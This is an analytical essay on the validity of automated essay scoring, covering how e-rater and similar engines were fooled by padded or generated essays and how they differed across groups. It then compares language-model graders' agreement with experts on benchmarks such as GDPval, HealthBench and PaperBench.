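### Did the study measure writing?

Perelman objected that Shermis and Hamner never defined writing ability. Raters scored sets 3 to 6 only for understanding of a text. One question was about the obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced in letting airships dock there, and the scoring notes listed acceptable answers, such as flammable gases and violent winds. Perelman thought a simple program could score these responses well by looking for key words, without assessing writing.

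Many responses were also short. In five of the eight sets, responses averaged between 99 and 173 words, about a paragraph. The organisers had removed paragraph breaks from the longer essays, so no engine could use the breaks to judge organisation. Morgan replied that his team had spent three months asking every state for long essays, and that the states themselves classified the short responses as essays.

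### Which human score is the standard?

The study compared human raters with each other, but compared the engines with a "resolved score" that combined the raters' scores. In sets 3 to 6, the resolved score was the higher of the two raters' scores. Perelman argued that this rule favoured the engines, because their developers could fit them to the higher score while each rater gave an honest opinion.

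If two raters each independently give a borderline essay a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time, they will agree 50% of the time. The higher of their two scores will be a 4 in three cases out of four, so an engine that always gives such essays a 4 will match that higher score 75% of the time without judging the essays any better than the raters do. The averages fit this explanation. In set 5, the raters' means were 2.31 and 2.35, the resolved mean was 2.51, and the engines' means ranged from 2.44 to 2.54.

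In sets 1 and 7, the resolved score was normally the sum of the two raters' scores, and set 8 appears to have used a similar rule. Like an average of several readers, a sum is easier to predict than one rater's score. If any two raters correlate at r, and all raters are interchangeable, a third rater's correlation with the sum of the other two is

2r / √(2 + 2r)

| Set | Two raters with each other | Third rater with the sum (calculated) | Median engine with the resolved score |
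|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The engines' apparent lead over humans nearly disappears, leaving the two about level. In sets 1 and 7, exact agreement is instead biased against the engines, because they had to predict a summed score on a scale with nearly twice as many points as each rater used. So their low exact agreement there is weak evidence that they were worse than people.

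Set 2 offers the only direct comparison between human raters and the engines, because its resolved score was the first rater's score. The second rater matched that score for ideas and style 76% of the time, while the engines matched it 55% to 70% of the time. The second rater also had higher values than every engine on both kinds of kappa, for both sets of scores. This is good evidence that humans were more consistent on one traditional argumentative essay topic, but one topic can't show whether they are more consistent in general.

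Shermis and Hamner reported no tests of statistical significance. Perelman pointed out that nine engines, nine sets of scores and five statistics gave 405 results, some of which could be high by chance. Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in 2013 that he had agreed not to run a regression analysis as a condition of testing the companies' software. He rejected most of the other criticisms and said that his critics did little research themselves. But Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang, researchers at ETS, which sells a scoring engine, analyzed the study in 2016. According to *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a critical review of machine scoring, their analysis refuted the claim that the engines had matched human reliability.

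### How much of the score is length?

Perelman argues in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that machines agree with human raters largely because both give higher scores to longer essays. He combined College Board research with other data, including results from his own tests at MIT. Length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes to write, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours.

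A share of 40% to 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.63 to 0.77, close to the correlations between human raters in the 2012 study. This supports Attali and Burstein's warning about scoring by length alone. The decline with time is harder to interpret, because the studies also differed in their students and tasks. If the MIT students' abilities varied less than those of other test-takers, that alone would have lowered the correlation.

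Removing length from a scoring formula is difficult. Attali and Burstein tried to choose features that were relatively independent of length, but two of them together still reflect it. The organisation score depends on the number of parts in an essay, and the development score is the average length of those parts. Multiplying the number of parts by their average length gives roughly the total number of words. Perelman cites later work by Attali and Powers, who found that they could replace both features with a word count. Some versions of e-rater used word count as a feature, and Ben-Simon and Bennett explain that ETS often fixed its weight by judgment to stop it from dominating.

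Length is not wholly irrelevant, since explaining an idea takes space, but a human rater can recognise when the extra words add nothing.

### Consistency, cost and speed

Automated scoring has the practical advantage of consistency. A fixed program gives an essay the same score every time, while a human rater's score can vary with fatigue or the essay read before it. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, notes that a program fitted to human scores can also reproduce the raters' biases, and would then apply them just as consistently.

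Attali and Burstein tested a more demanding form of consistency, whether students' scores held steady across topics, using pairs of essays by nearly 2,000 school students. A student's two e-rater scores correlated at 0.59, while the averages of two human raters' scores correlated at 0.58. One machine score was therefore about as stable across topics as the average of two human scores. After correcting for unreliability, they estimated the correlation between machine and human scores at 0.97.

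This is strong evidence that the two methods ranked these students similarly, but weaker evidence that e-rater measured the qualities readers value, because a student who writes quickly may produce long essays on both topics. Attali and Burstein cite a study in which a multiple-choice writing test had a corrected correlation of 0.90 with students' essays.

Essay-scoring machines are clearly fast. *Should Computers Grade Student Essays* (Ravitch, 2013) cites a report that ETS's program could grade 16,000 essays in 20 seconds. More than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and wrote over 1.3 million essays, which the program could grade in less than half an hour at that rate. Human scoring requires an organisation to recruit, train and monitor raters, and to pay for every reading. Developing a scoring engine is expensive, but each additional essay costs little to score, so the savings grow with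 the number of essays.

Despite these advantages, testing organisations did not rely on machines alone for important exams. Smarter Balanced, a group of states developing school tests, planned in 2010 to have machines score all its writing. By 2013, it had assigned 40% of the writing section to people because the technology had improved more slowly than the group expected. Zhang, who worked at ETS, wrote that automated scoring was not mature enough to be used alone when the result had serious consequences. ETS combined e-rater's score with human ratings on the TOEFL. On the GRE, it reported only human scores and used e-rater to decide when an essay needed another human reader.

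## Why did agreement with raters not show that essay scores were valid?

High agreement shows that an engine can reproduce human scores on essays like the ones in the study, but not how it will score essays written with the engine in mind. In an ETS experiment, writers who knew how e-rater worked often got higher scores from it than from human readers, and computer-generated gibberish later earned top marks. Machine scores also differed from human scores for some groups of test-takers. The best defence of e-rater is that it measures some real writing skills and works well alongside a human reader.

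The argument against relying on agreement runs as follows:

1. Developers measured agreement on essays that people had written for human readers.
2. A writer can supply a proxy without having the quality it stands for.
3. People who know that a machine will score them have a reason to do this.
4. Agreement may therefore fall once the machine's score counts, however high it was before.

In *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) tested e-rater on more than 750,000 GRE essays from September 2006 to September 2007. ETS did not begin using e-rater on the exam until 2008, so the people who wrote those essays had little reason to write for a machine.

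Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, uses a house full of books to show how a proxy can fail to reflect its construct. The owner is probably well read, but interior decorators also buy books by the foot. Essay engines rely on proxies with the same weakness. In the invented scoring model from the previous section, vocabulary had 30% of the weight. A student who memorises rare words and raises the vocabulary measure by one standard deviation gains 0.3 / 0.8 × 1.31, or about half a point on the six-point scale, even if the essay is no better.

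Agreement with raters would be incomplete evidence of validity even if nobody tried to fool the machine. In *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000) point out that humans and machines might agree because both reward something irrelevant, such as length. An ETS article acknowledges that researchers also know little about how raters reach their decisions. Ben-Simon and Bennett therefore call for evidence that machine scores are related to other measures of writing and that the scoring process makes sense. In 2007 they found few studies of the first and hardly any of the second.

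### Writers who tried to fool e-rater

ETS looked for e-rater's weaknesses before using it on the GRE. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (*Stumping E-Rater*, 2001) invited writing experts to trick the program. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing assessment specialists. They received a description of e-rater's methods, including the cue words it searched for. The researchers asked them to write two essays on each of two GRE topics, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low.

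Two trained readers scored the 63 essays without knowing what each writer had intended. The table compares the results with those for ordinary GRE essays in the study from 2000.

| Agreement | Ordinary essays | Essays meant to fool e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, same score | 68% | 52% |
| Reader and e-rater, same score | 48% | 34% |
| Two readers, within one point | 99% | 92% |
| Reader and e-rater, within one point | 94% | 65% |

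The two readers' scores for the trick essays correlated at 0.82, while e-rater's correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. These essays varied more in quality than ordinary ones, which normally raises correlations, so the low figures are strong evidence that e-rater was measuring something other than what the readers were judging.

Inflating a score was much easier than lowering one. Powers and colleagues report that e-rater scored an essay above the readers' average in 26 of the 30 cases where the writer had predicted it, and by at least two points in 8 of them. Predictions of an undeserved low score came true in only 10 of 24 cases. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Rambling or illogical essays also did well if they used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment* (Haswell, Donnelly and colleagues,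 2012) reports that the essays e-rater marked too low included ones with subtle transitions and frequent literary allusions.

The writers knew more about e-rater than most students would, and they were testing an early version, so their success rate is a poor guide to how many exam candidates could do the same. But their success does show that agreement with raters on ordinary essays does not guarantee agreement on essays written for e-rater.

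### Top marks for gibberish

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator. The user enters one to three keywords, and BABEL produces paragraphs that look grammatical and use long, rare words but make no sense. One essay that received a top mark contains the claim that "theatre is the most fundamental analysis of human life" and then discusses gamma rays and pendulums. The team wrote the program in only four weekly meetings, and its essays earned high scores from all four scoring engines they could try.

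They tested e-rater through ScoreItNow, a website where people preparing for the GRE could pay for practice scores. BABEL's essays were normally about 500 words long. To get longer ones, they generated two essays from the same keywords and randomly shuffled the paragraphs together. They received scores for 38 essays, half on each of the GRE's two tasks. The issue task asked for an opinion on a general statement, and the argument task asked for a critique of someone else's reasoning.

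Of the 38 essays, 16 received the top mark of 6, and none scored below 4. The totals below come from Perelman's *BABEL Generator* page, which lists every essay's score and word count.

| Length | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600–949 words | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950–999 words | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The essays were equally meaningless, so the higher scores of the long ones are good evidence that e-rater rewarded length for its own sake. Essays still got high scores when their paragraphs were shuffled. E-rater rejected one essay of 1,071 words because it was over the length limit.

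Students couldn't run BABEL in an exam room, and few would write such nonsense unaided, but they could use the same tricks in moderation. Haswell and colleagues describe a test by Scott Elliott, a reporter for the *Dayton Daily News*, who wrote one essay as well as he could and another with long paragraphs, bureaucratic vocabulary and absurd content. E-rater gave the serious essay a 5 and the absurd one a 6, while an English teacher gave them a 6+ and a 1.

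Small changes to an essay seem to have little effect on its score. In a 2014 study by Bejar and colleagues at ETS, a program replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that this is only 10 words in a 200-word essay. A coached student could change more than that without writing complete nonsense, and neither experiment measured how much such a student could gain.

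### A detector for BABEL essays

ETS responded by trying to detect the gibberish. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes a classifier trained on BABEL essays and good-faith essays for five writing tasks. Using features that e-rater already measured, the classifier told the two kinds of essay apart with 100% accuracy.

A detector is useful only if it doesn't penalize honest writers. The researchers' detector flagged 76 of 434,656 real exam responses, or about one in 5,700. Human experts had already given all 76 the lowest score or judged them impossible to score, so the flags would not have harmed a competent writer.

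They also tried a more general method that measures how closely related an essay's words are in meaning. It represents each word as a list of numbers learned from a large collection of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. An essay that jumps from holidays to gluttony to Libertarians gets a low score for cohesion. The method only partly separated BABEL essays from real ones, and how well it worked depended on the task. In December 2023, ETS obtained a patent for a detector of computer-generated nonsense, with Cahill and colleagues as the inventors.

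Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that did not exist, because students cannot use BABEL in an exam. He thought the detector would almost certainly miss a student who padded an essay and memorised long words. Cahill and colleagues partly agree. They call BABEL an extreme case and write that developers will not foresee every trick and need the writing community to find weaknesses.

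Perelman also points to the scores that e-rater gave the flagged essays. By his account of their data, the 2016 version still gave BABEL essays 3s and 4s on two tasks that resemble the GRE's. About three-quarters of the BABEL essays on what was probably a test for future teachers got a 5, as did nearly all of those on a summary task for learners of English. The flag would stop anyone from receiving these scores, but e-rater's scoring still did not distinguish meaningful essays from nonsense.

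### Differences between groups

An engine can also agree well with raters overall and still favour or penalise particular groups. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared e-rater's scores on GRE essays with human scores by gender, ethnicity and country. Average scores were close for most groups. On the issue task, for every American gender and ethnic group, e-rater's scores correlated more highly with a human rater's scores than a second human rater's did.

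Test-takers from mainland China were the main exception. On the issue task, e-rater gave them an average of 3.74 and human raters gave them 3.29. E-rater also scored them higher on the argument task, but by less. It scored African American test-takers lower than human raters did on the argument task, with averages of about 3.1 and 3.3. A high correlation within a group can hide such differences, because a constant gap between two sets of scores does not lower the correlation.

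Bridgeman and colleagues suggest that coaching may explain the Chinese scores. Coaching schools in mainland China encourage students to memorise long, grammatical passages that fit many topics. A human rater may recognise such a passage as somewhat off topic and lower the score, while e-rater rewards its structure and vocabulary. If this is right, many students adapted to the test, although they may have memorised the passages to impress human raters rather than e-rater.

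Two patterns support the coaching explanation. The difference was larger on the issue task, where generic text is easier to use than in a critique of a particular argument. It was also much smaller for Taiwan, although people there speak the same language, which suggests the cause is how students prepare. When ETS shortened the GRE in 2023, it dropped the argument task and kept the issue task, where the difference had been larger.

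Another possible cause, proposed by Perelman, is that e-rater overlooked errors that human raters penalised. Native speakers of Mandarin often make errors with prepositions and with articles such as "a" and "the". Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, found only about 40% of article errors in one study and about 25% of preposition errors in others. But if this were the main cause, essays from Taiwan should have shown a similar difference.

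*Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, 2011) reports further evidence on these differences from 2009 and 2010 data. On the issue task, test-takers from mainland China wrote longer essays than average, with more sophisticated vocabulary and higher scores for organisation. They also made more language errors than average, which e-rater detected, so memorised passages of correct English cannot be the whole explanation.

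The researchers then had five experts rescore and review 403 essays on which e-rater and the human raters had disagreed most. The experts' comments suggested that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, gave too much credit for length, and sometimes gave too little credit for content. Human raters appeared to use conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features, so extra length can make up for grammatical errors in its scores. A rule such as "an essay with serious language errors cannot score above 3" (an invented example) would cap the score regardless of length.

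For African American writers, Perelman suggests that the program's uneven error detection has the opposite effect. Some forms of African American English use different verb forms from standard English, and e-rater is good at finding these. This explanation is plausible, but he cites no experiment that isolates the effect. The difference in averages also does not show which score is more accurate, since human raters can be biased too.

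### Does e-rater measure real writing skills?

Paul Deane, a researcher at ETS, defended e-rater in 2013 by arguing that it measures skills every writer needs. In Perelman's summary of the argument, e-rater assesses vocabulary, accuracy and fluency (the ability to produce text easily), and writers who have mastered these can give more attention to the argument and the reader. On this view, a high score is evidence of the foundations of good writing, even though e-rater cannot judge the reasoning.

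Perelman objects that much of the research behind this claim used 12- or 15-minute essays by children in middle-class suburbs. Later studies looked mainly at the mental effort of spelling and handwriting, which matters less for adults who type with a spelling checker. His objection is reasonable for GRE candidates, though fluency may still help them. The larger problem with Deane's defence is that a student can pad an essay without being a fluent writer. The defence also leaves part of what the test is meant to measure, such as the quality of an argument, for someone else to judge.

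In the 2000 study, Powers and colleagues compared e-rater's scores with other evidence about the same people to find out whether the scores reflect writing ability outside the exam. They had usable data on about 1,700 prospective graduate students from 26 colleges. The correlations in the table come from the roughly 900 who had written one essay for each GRE task.

| Other evidence of writing skill | One human reader | E-rater | Two human readers | One reader plus e-rater |
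|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, graded by trained essay readers | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Grades in courses with much writing | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Students' comparison of themselves with peers | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| The same coursework, graded by professors | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Writing accomplishments, such as publications | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

E-rater did slightly worse than one human reader on most measures, but adding it to one reader gave much of the benefit of adding a second reader. Human scores had their largest advantage over e-rater when both were compared with trained readers' grades for coursework. This may be partly because trained readers also produced the exam's human scores. The advantage nearly disappeared when the comparison used professors' grades for the same coursework.

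All these correlations are low, partly because the other evidence is unreliable. The two pieces of coursework had a reliability of 0.57. Spearman's formula corrects for this by dividing the correlations in the first row by √0.57, which raises them to 0.41 for one human reader, 0.32 for e-rater and 0.50 for two readers. Even after this correction, two readers' scores on a timed exam were only a moderate indication of how well someone wrote in class.

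Later versions of e-rater did better. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues found that its scores generally correlated more strongly than human scores with results on other parts of the GRE and with undergraduate grades. This is stronger evidence of validity than agreement alone, because those measures do not depend on the same essay raters. However, the essays were again written before ETS used e-rater on the exam, so the findings do not show how coaching would affect its scores.

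Two studies of another engine, IntelliMetric, were less favourable. Haswell and colleagues summarise a study by Wang and Brown (2008), which found no correlation (0.01) between IntelliMetric's scores and students' later results on a state essay exam. Human ratings of the same essays correlated with those results at 0.35. In a study by James (2007) of university students in introductory courses, IntelliMetric identified 1 of the 18 students who would not succeed, and human raters identified 6. IntelliMetric and e-rater use different features, so these results are not direct evidence against e-rater.

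Randy Bennett and Isaac Bejar argued in 1998 that validity depends on more than the scoring program. Developers also have to define what the test measures, design the tasks and decide how to use the results, and each choice affects the others. Developers can therefore respond to gaming by changing the task instead of the scoring program. The revised GRE, for example, gives test-takers more specific instructions, such as to examine an argument's unstated assumptions, partly to discourage general, memorised answers.

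In *E-rater Performance on GRE Essay Variants*, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) tested the new instructions with 17,356 essays. On the argument task, e-rater's correlation with a human rater was 0.74, the same as between two human raters. On the issue task, it was 0.82, compared with 0.77 between two human raters. The volunteers wrote these essays after finishing the real exam and had little reason to use memorised text, so the study could not show whether the new instructions discouraged it.

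### Warning flags and human readers

The trick essays also led ETS to add warning flags. Powers and colleagues explain in a 2014 summary that later versions of e-rater flag heavy repetition and send such essays directly to human raters. Other flags mark essays that are off topic or of unusual length. In the GRE evaluation, the flags caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human raters had scored zero. But a zero is for an essay that does not respond to the task at all, which is easier to detect than a padded one.

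The main safeguard on the GRE was a human reader. ETS had considered averaging e-rater's score with one human score, but chose a more cautious procedure because of the differences between groups:

1. A trained reader scores the essay.
2. E-rater scores it separately.
3. If the two scores are within half a point, the reader's score stands.
4. If they are further apart, a second person reads the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores.

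Under this procedure, a 6 from e-rater would not help a BABEL essay. The first reader would give the essay a very low score, and the disagreement with e-rater would bring in a second reader, who would probably do the same. The procedure also keeps e-rater's bias toward essays from mainland China out of the reported scores.

*E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) describes a study of 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing exam twice. The study tested how well different scoring methods on one exam predicted the score on the other, which came from at least four human ratings.

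| Scoring method for each essay | Predictions within half a point |
|---|---|
| One human reader | 72.9% |
| One human reader, checked by e-rater | 75.5% |
| Two human readers | 76.6% |
| One human reader averaged with e-rater | 77.7% |

Using e-rater to check human scores kept most of the accuracy of a second reader at a lower cost. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second human reading, instead of all of them. Averaging human and e-rater scores gave the most accurate predictions, but it also gives test-takers a reason to write in ways that raise their e-rater scores.

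ETS's descriptions conflict on whether it averages the human and e-rater scores. According to the 2012 papers, only human ratings determine the final score. Perelman quotes undated ETS web pages, which he consulted in 2020, that describe the final score as the average of the two scores when they closely agree. If the half-point limit still applied, e-rater could move an essay's score by at most a quarter of a point.

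A human reader can catch an automated grader's error only if the reader doesn't make the same error. If the grader and a tired reader both give a padded essay a high mark, their scores agree and nobody looks again. Because the check relies on disagreement, it works best against the most obvious tricks.

### What do students learn to write?

Many writing teachers object to machine scoring even where the scores are accurate. In 2004, the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an American association of college writing teachers, opposed all use of machine scores in writing assessment. According to Haswell and colleagues, it argued that writing is communication between people, that machine scoring hides the criteria for good work, and that using it would lead students to think colleges do not value writing as communication. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, from the National Council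 of Teachers of English, acknowledges that machines might reduce costs but raises similar concerns about plans to use them in school tests.

These objections are partly about teaching. Perelman argues that if machines score important exams, teachers will have to drill students in word lists, padding and the five-paragraph essay. He also thinks this would be unfair, because wealthier students can pay for courses that teach what raises machine scores, while others may believe the official advice to focus on critical thinking.

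The writer Maja Wilson showed that following a machine's advice can make good prose worse. She submitted "My Name", a chapter from Sandra Cisneros's novel *The House on Mango Street*, to the program Criterion, which flagged problems with its repetition, sentences, organisation and development. Wilson then revised the chapter as the program recommended, adding an introduction, a thesis statement, a conclusion and 270 words. The result was a wordy, formulaic five-paragraph essay.

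Teaching to the test also happens when people do the scoring. In 1983, Kenneth Bruffee described readers at Brooklyn College who found a batch of placement essays that all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. The students had learned a formula, but the readers noticed it and could take it into account, whereas a program that counts transition words would give the essays higher scores for it.

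Some evidence also suggests that machine feedback helps. In a large study by Yigal Attali (2004) of students in grades 6 to 12, essays revised with Criterion had fewer errors and were more likely to include parts such as an introduction and a conclusion. Criterion measures these features, so the study does not show that the essays became more persuasive. It also did not record whether teachers had helped.

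*Validity of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, 2024, a reprint of a 2003 article) explains why writing teachers and measurement specialists often talked past each other. The teachers tended to criticise individual programs without engaging with the developers' evidence, and to dismiss measurement specialists as believers in objective numbers. But Messick's account of validity, itself from the measurement side, includes the consequences of testing, so a test's effect on teaching is a legitimate question for both sides. To answer it, researchers would have to compare what students write and learn before and after a machine starts scoring their essays.

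### Language models and AI-written essays

Newer engines use language models, which process whole passages instead of a short list of features chosen by developers, so they should be harder to fool with shuffled paragraphs or gibberish. But when a model is trained to reproduce human scores, agreement with raters is still not enough to show that its scores are valid. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained a model called XLNet to score students' persuasive essays. It agreed well with human raters on three measures, and they then looked for differences by gender, ethnicity and whether students were still learning English.

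A general-purpose language model can also score essays from a rubric without any training on human scores. In 2024, *The Hechinger Report* described an ETS study in which GPT-4o scored more than 13,000 school essays. On a six-point scale, its scores averaged about 0.9 points lower than those of human raters, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students. These figures come from one 2024 model prompted in one way, so they may not hold for 2026 models. But they show that a new kind of scoring engine can introduce its own group differences.

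Language models have also made it easy for students to produce the features that earn high scores from older engines. *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (2023) notes that about five years earlier, even untrained readers could easily recognise machine-written essays. By 2023, researchers were developing statistical detectors that used measures such as how predictable the text was to a language model.

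In *AI-Generated Essays*, also from 2024, Zhong, Hao and colleagues at ETS found that e-rater had limitations in scoring AI-written essays. They proposed changing the weights of its features and adding new ones that reflect deeper thinking. A better scoring engine would solve only part of the problem, because a language model's essay, unlike BABEL's gibberish, may be coherent and deserve a good mark, which human readers might also give it. That mark would still not measure the student's own ability. Supervision and software restrictions can prevent this in exams, but coursework is harder to control.

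Testing programs have differed in how much they trust machine scores. Australia planned to fully introduce automated scoring in NAPLAN, its national school test, by 2020, but postponed the plan indefinitely after criticism. In 2024, Texas began using an automated engine to score most written answers on its state tests. *The Texas Tribune* reported that people would rescore about a quarter of the answers, including those the engine scored with low confidence. The state had trained the engine on about 3,000 answers that people had already scored, and it was not a general-purpose chatbot.

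Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* defends such uses within limits. It accepts that machines do not understand irony, humour or creativity, but argues that they score grammar and other structural features at least as well as humans do, and that they have improved at scoring content. That supports giving machines part of the work. In Texas, however, the machine's score is final for most answers. An essay that the engine overrates with high confidence may never reach a human reader, whereas on the GRE a person read every essay.

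## How well do language-model graders match experts outside programming?

On medical answers and research ideas, the better language-model graders agree with an expert about as closely as a second expert does. On office work such as slide decks and spreadsheets, a 2025 grader came within about five percentage points of the agreement between experts. Graders of mathematical proofs have mostly fallen well short of that level. Experts often disagree about such work, so matching a second expert is a modest standard. A grader can apply every criterion in a rubric as an expert would and still reach a different overall verdict, because the rubric may omit something the expert cares about.

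### Agreement with experts and between experts

For GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI had professionals in the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's work on the same task, without labels showing which was which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tasks took an experienced professional seven hours on average, and that each comparison took more than an hour on average. To save time, OpenAI built an automated grader on GPT-5 that makes the same comparison.

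Agreement between the automated grader and experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts. In each comparison, a grader's score is 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, averaged over the comparisons.

The automated grader's 65.7% and the experts' 70.8% overstate how well each agreed, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would never be more than half a point off and so would score at least 50%. The automated grader scored 15.7 points above 50%, and the experts scored 20.8 points above it. By this measure, the grader achieved at most about three-quarters of the experts' agreement, compared with 93% if the raw percentages are divided.

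Both rates were highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a human's, so the rates may be too high for the stronger models of 2026. They also exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader could not handle reliably for reasons such as its lack of internet access.

HealthBench, also from OpenAI, uses rubrics instead of comparisons. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion. To check such verdicts, OpenAI collected verdicts from physicians on 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, counted 60,896 of these physician verdicts, usually from two physicians per case. The physicians considered the criterion met 77% of the time and disagreed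 with each other on 22.5% of the cases.

With so many positive verdicts, a grader that always answered "met" would agree with a physician 77% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses a statistic called macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", it takes

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the grader's verdicts of that kind that the physician also gave, and R is the share of the physician's verdicts of that kind that the grader also gave. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 values. The grader that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

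*MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a project to train medical language models, measured how well language-model graders agreed with physicians' verdicts, and how well the physicians agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and a smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698. The physicians scored 0.672 on the same statistic when each was compared with the others who had judged the same case. Both models therefore matched a physician's verdict at least as well as another physician did.

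The physicians did not agree closely. Pairs of physicians gave different verdicts about 22% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.38. Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that some physicians were stricter than others, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Clearer conversations might therefore make verdicts more consistent, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

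In OpenAI's PaperBench, AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing and running the code from scratch. One author of each paper helped write its rubric, a tree of requirements that ends in pass-or-fail criteria, with 8,316 criteria across the 20 papers. Experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, whereas a grader running OpenAI's o3-mini did it for about $66. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested several graders on attempts that experts had already graded. Random verdicts scored an F1 of 0.49, GPT-4o 0.73, o3-mini 0.83 and o1 0.84. Because the test treats the experts' grades as correct, it cannot show how many of the remaining differences were the experts' mistakes.

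Newer graders have done well on a more subjective task. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several language models scored 72 AI-written research ideas on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with the experts' at 0.59. Weaker models did worse, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness, on which the experts also agreed least.

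By Spearman's formula, even a flawless grader would have a correlation of √0.57, or about 0.75, with one of these experts. GPT-6 Astra's correlation of 0.59 is about 78% of that maximum. With only 72 ideas, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1 or more, so its lead over the experts is too small to be meaningful.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites a similar result from MedHELM, a set of 121 clinical tasks. The intraclass correlation between a panel of language models and clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this statistic usually falls if one rater consistently gives higher scores than another.

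An average of this kind can hide a disagreement about what the rubric means. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. They agreed well where the exam's regulations prescribed how to award marks. Where the regulations left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner's judgment, two examiners followed one coherent reading and the third followed another. Of the 26 models, 22 came close to the majority's reading. If a testing organisation chose the grader that agreed best with its examiners, it would adopt the majority's reading without deciding whether that reading was right.

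### How researchers measure a grader's biases

Language-model graders can favour longer work, confident prose, the piece they read first, or work by related models. An overall agreement rate does not show these biases, so each needs its own test.

Researchers measure position bias by showing a grader the same pair of works twice, once in each order. Suppose a grader prefers report A 60% of the time when A comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. The order has shifted the result by 15 percentage points, and the average of 52.5% is a fairer estimate of how often the grader prefers A. This form of position bias does not arise when a grader scores one piece of work at a time against a rubric.

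Researchers can measure length bias by padding a text with repetition, as the writers who tricked e-rater did, and checking whether its score rises. They can also compare scores for long and short texts that experts consider equally good. The models trained for *MeditronFO* wrote longer answers than the originals, so the paper reports its HealthBench gains both with and without an adjustment for length. Such an adjustment may overcorrect, because a longer answer may contain more of the advice a patient needs.

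Some of the advantage of long answers comes from the rubric rather than the grader. If most criteria give points for including a particular fact, an answer that mentions everything will meet more of them, even if the grader makes no mistakes. Criteria that subtract points for irrelevant or misleading material can reduce this advantage.

The evidence on whether graders favour related models is mixed. GDPval's grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models often favour their own answers. Strong work is also harder to rank, and experts agree less about it. But this is unlikely to fully explain the result, because the grader came closer to experts' level of agreement with each other on other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which had the best results.

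Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, looked for the same bias in the grading of university-level mathematics. Seven language models graded more than 1,300 AI-written proofs that experts had also scored on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used a regression to control for proof quality, as judged by the experts, and each grader's usual strictness. Sharing a model family with the proof's author changed a grader's score by between −0.014 and +0.033, which is negligible. The results may differ from GDPval's because GDPval's grader had to choose between two pieces of work, while these graders scored one proof at a time.

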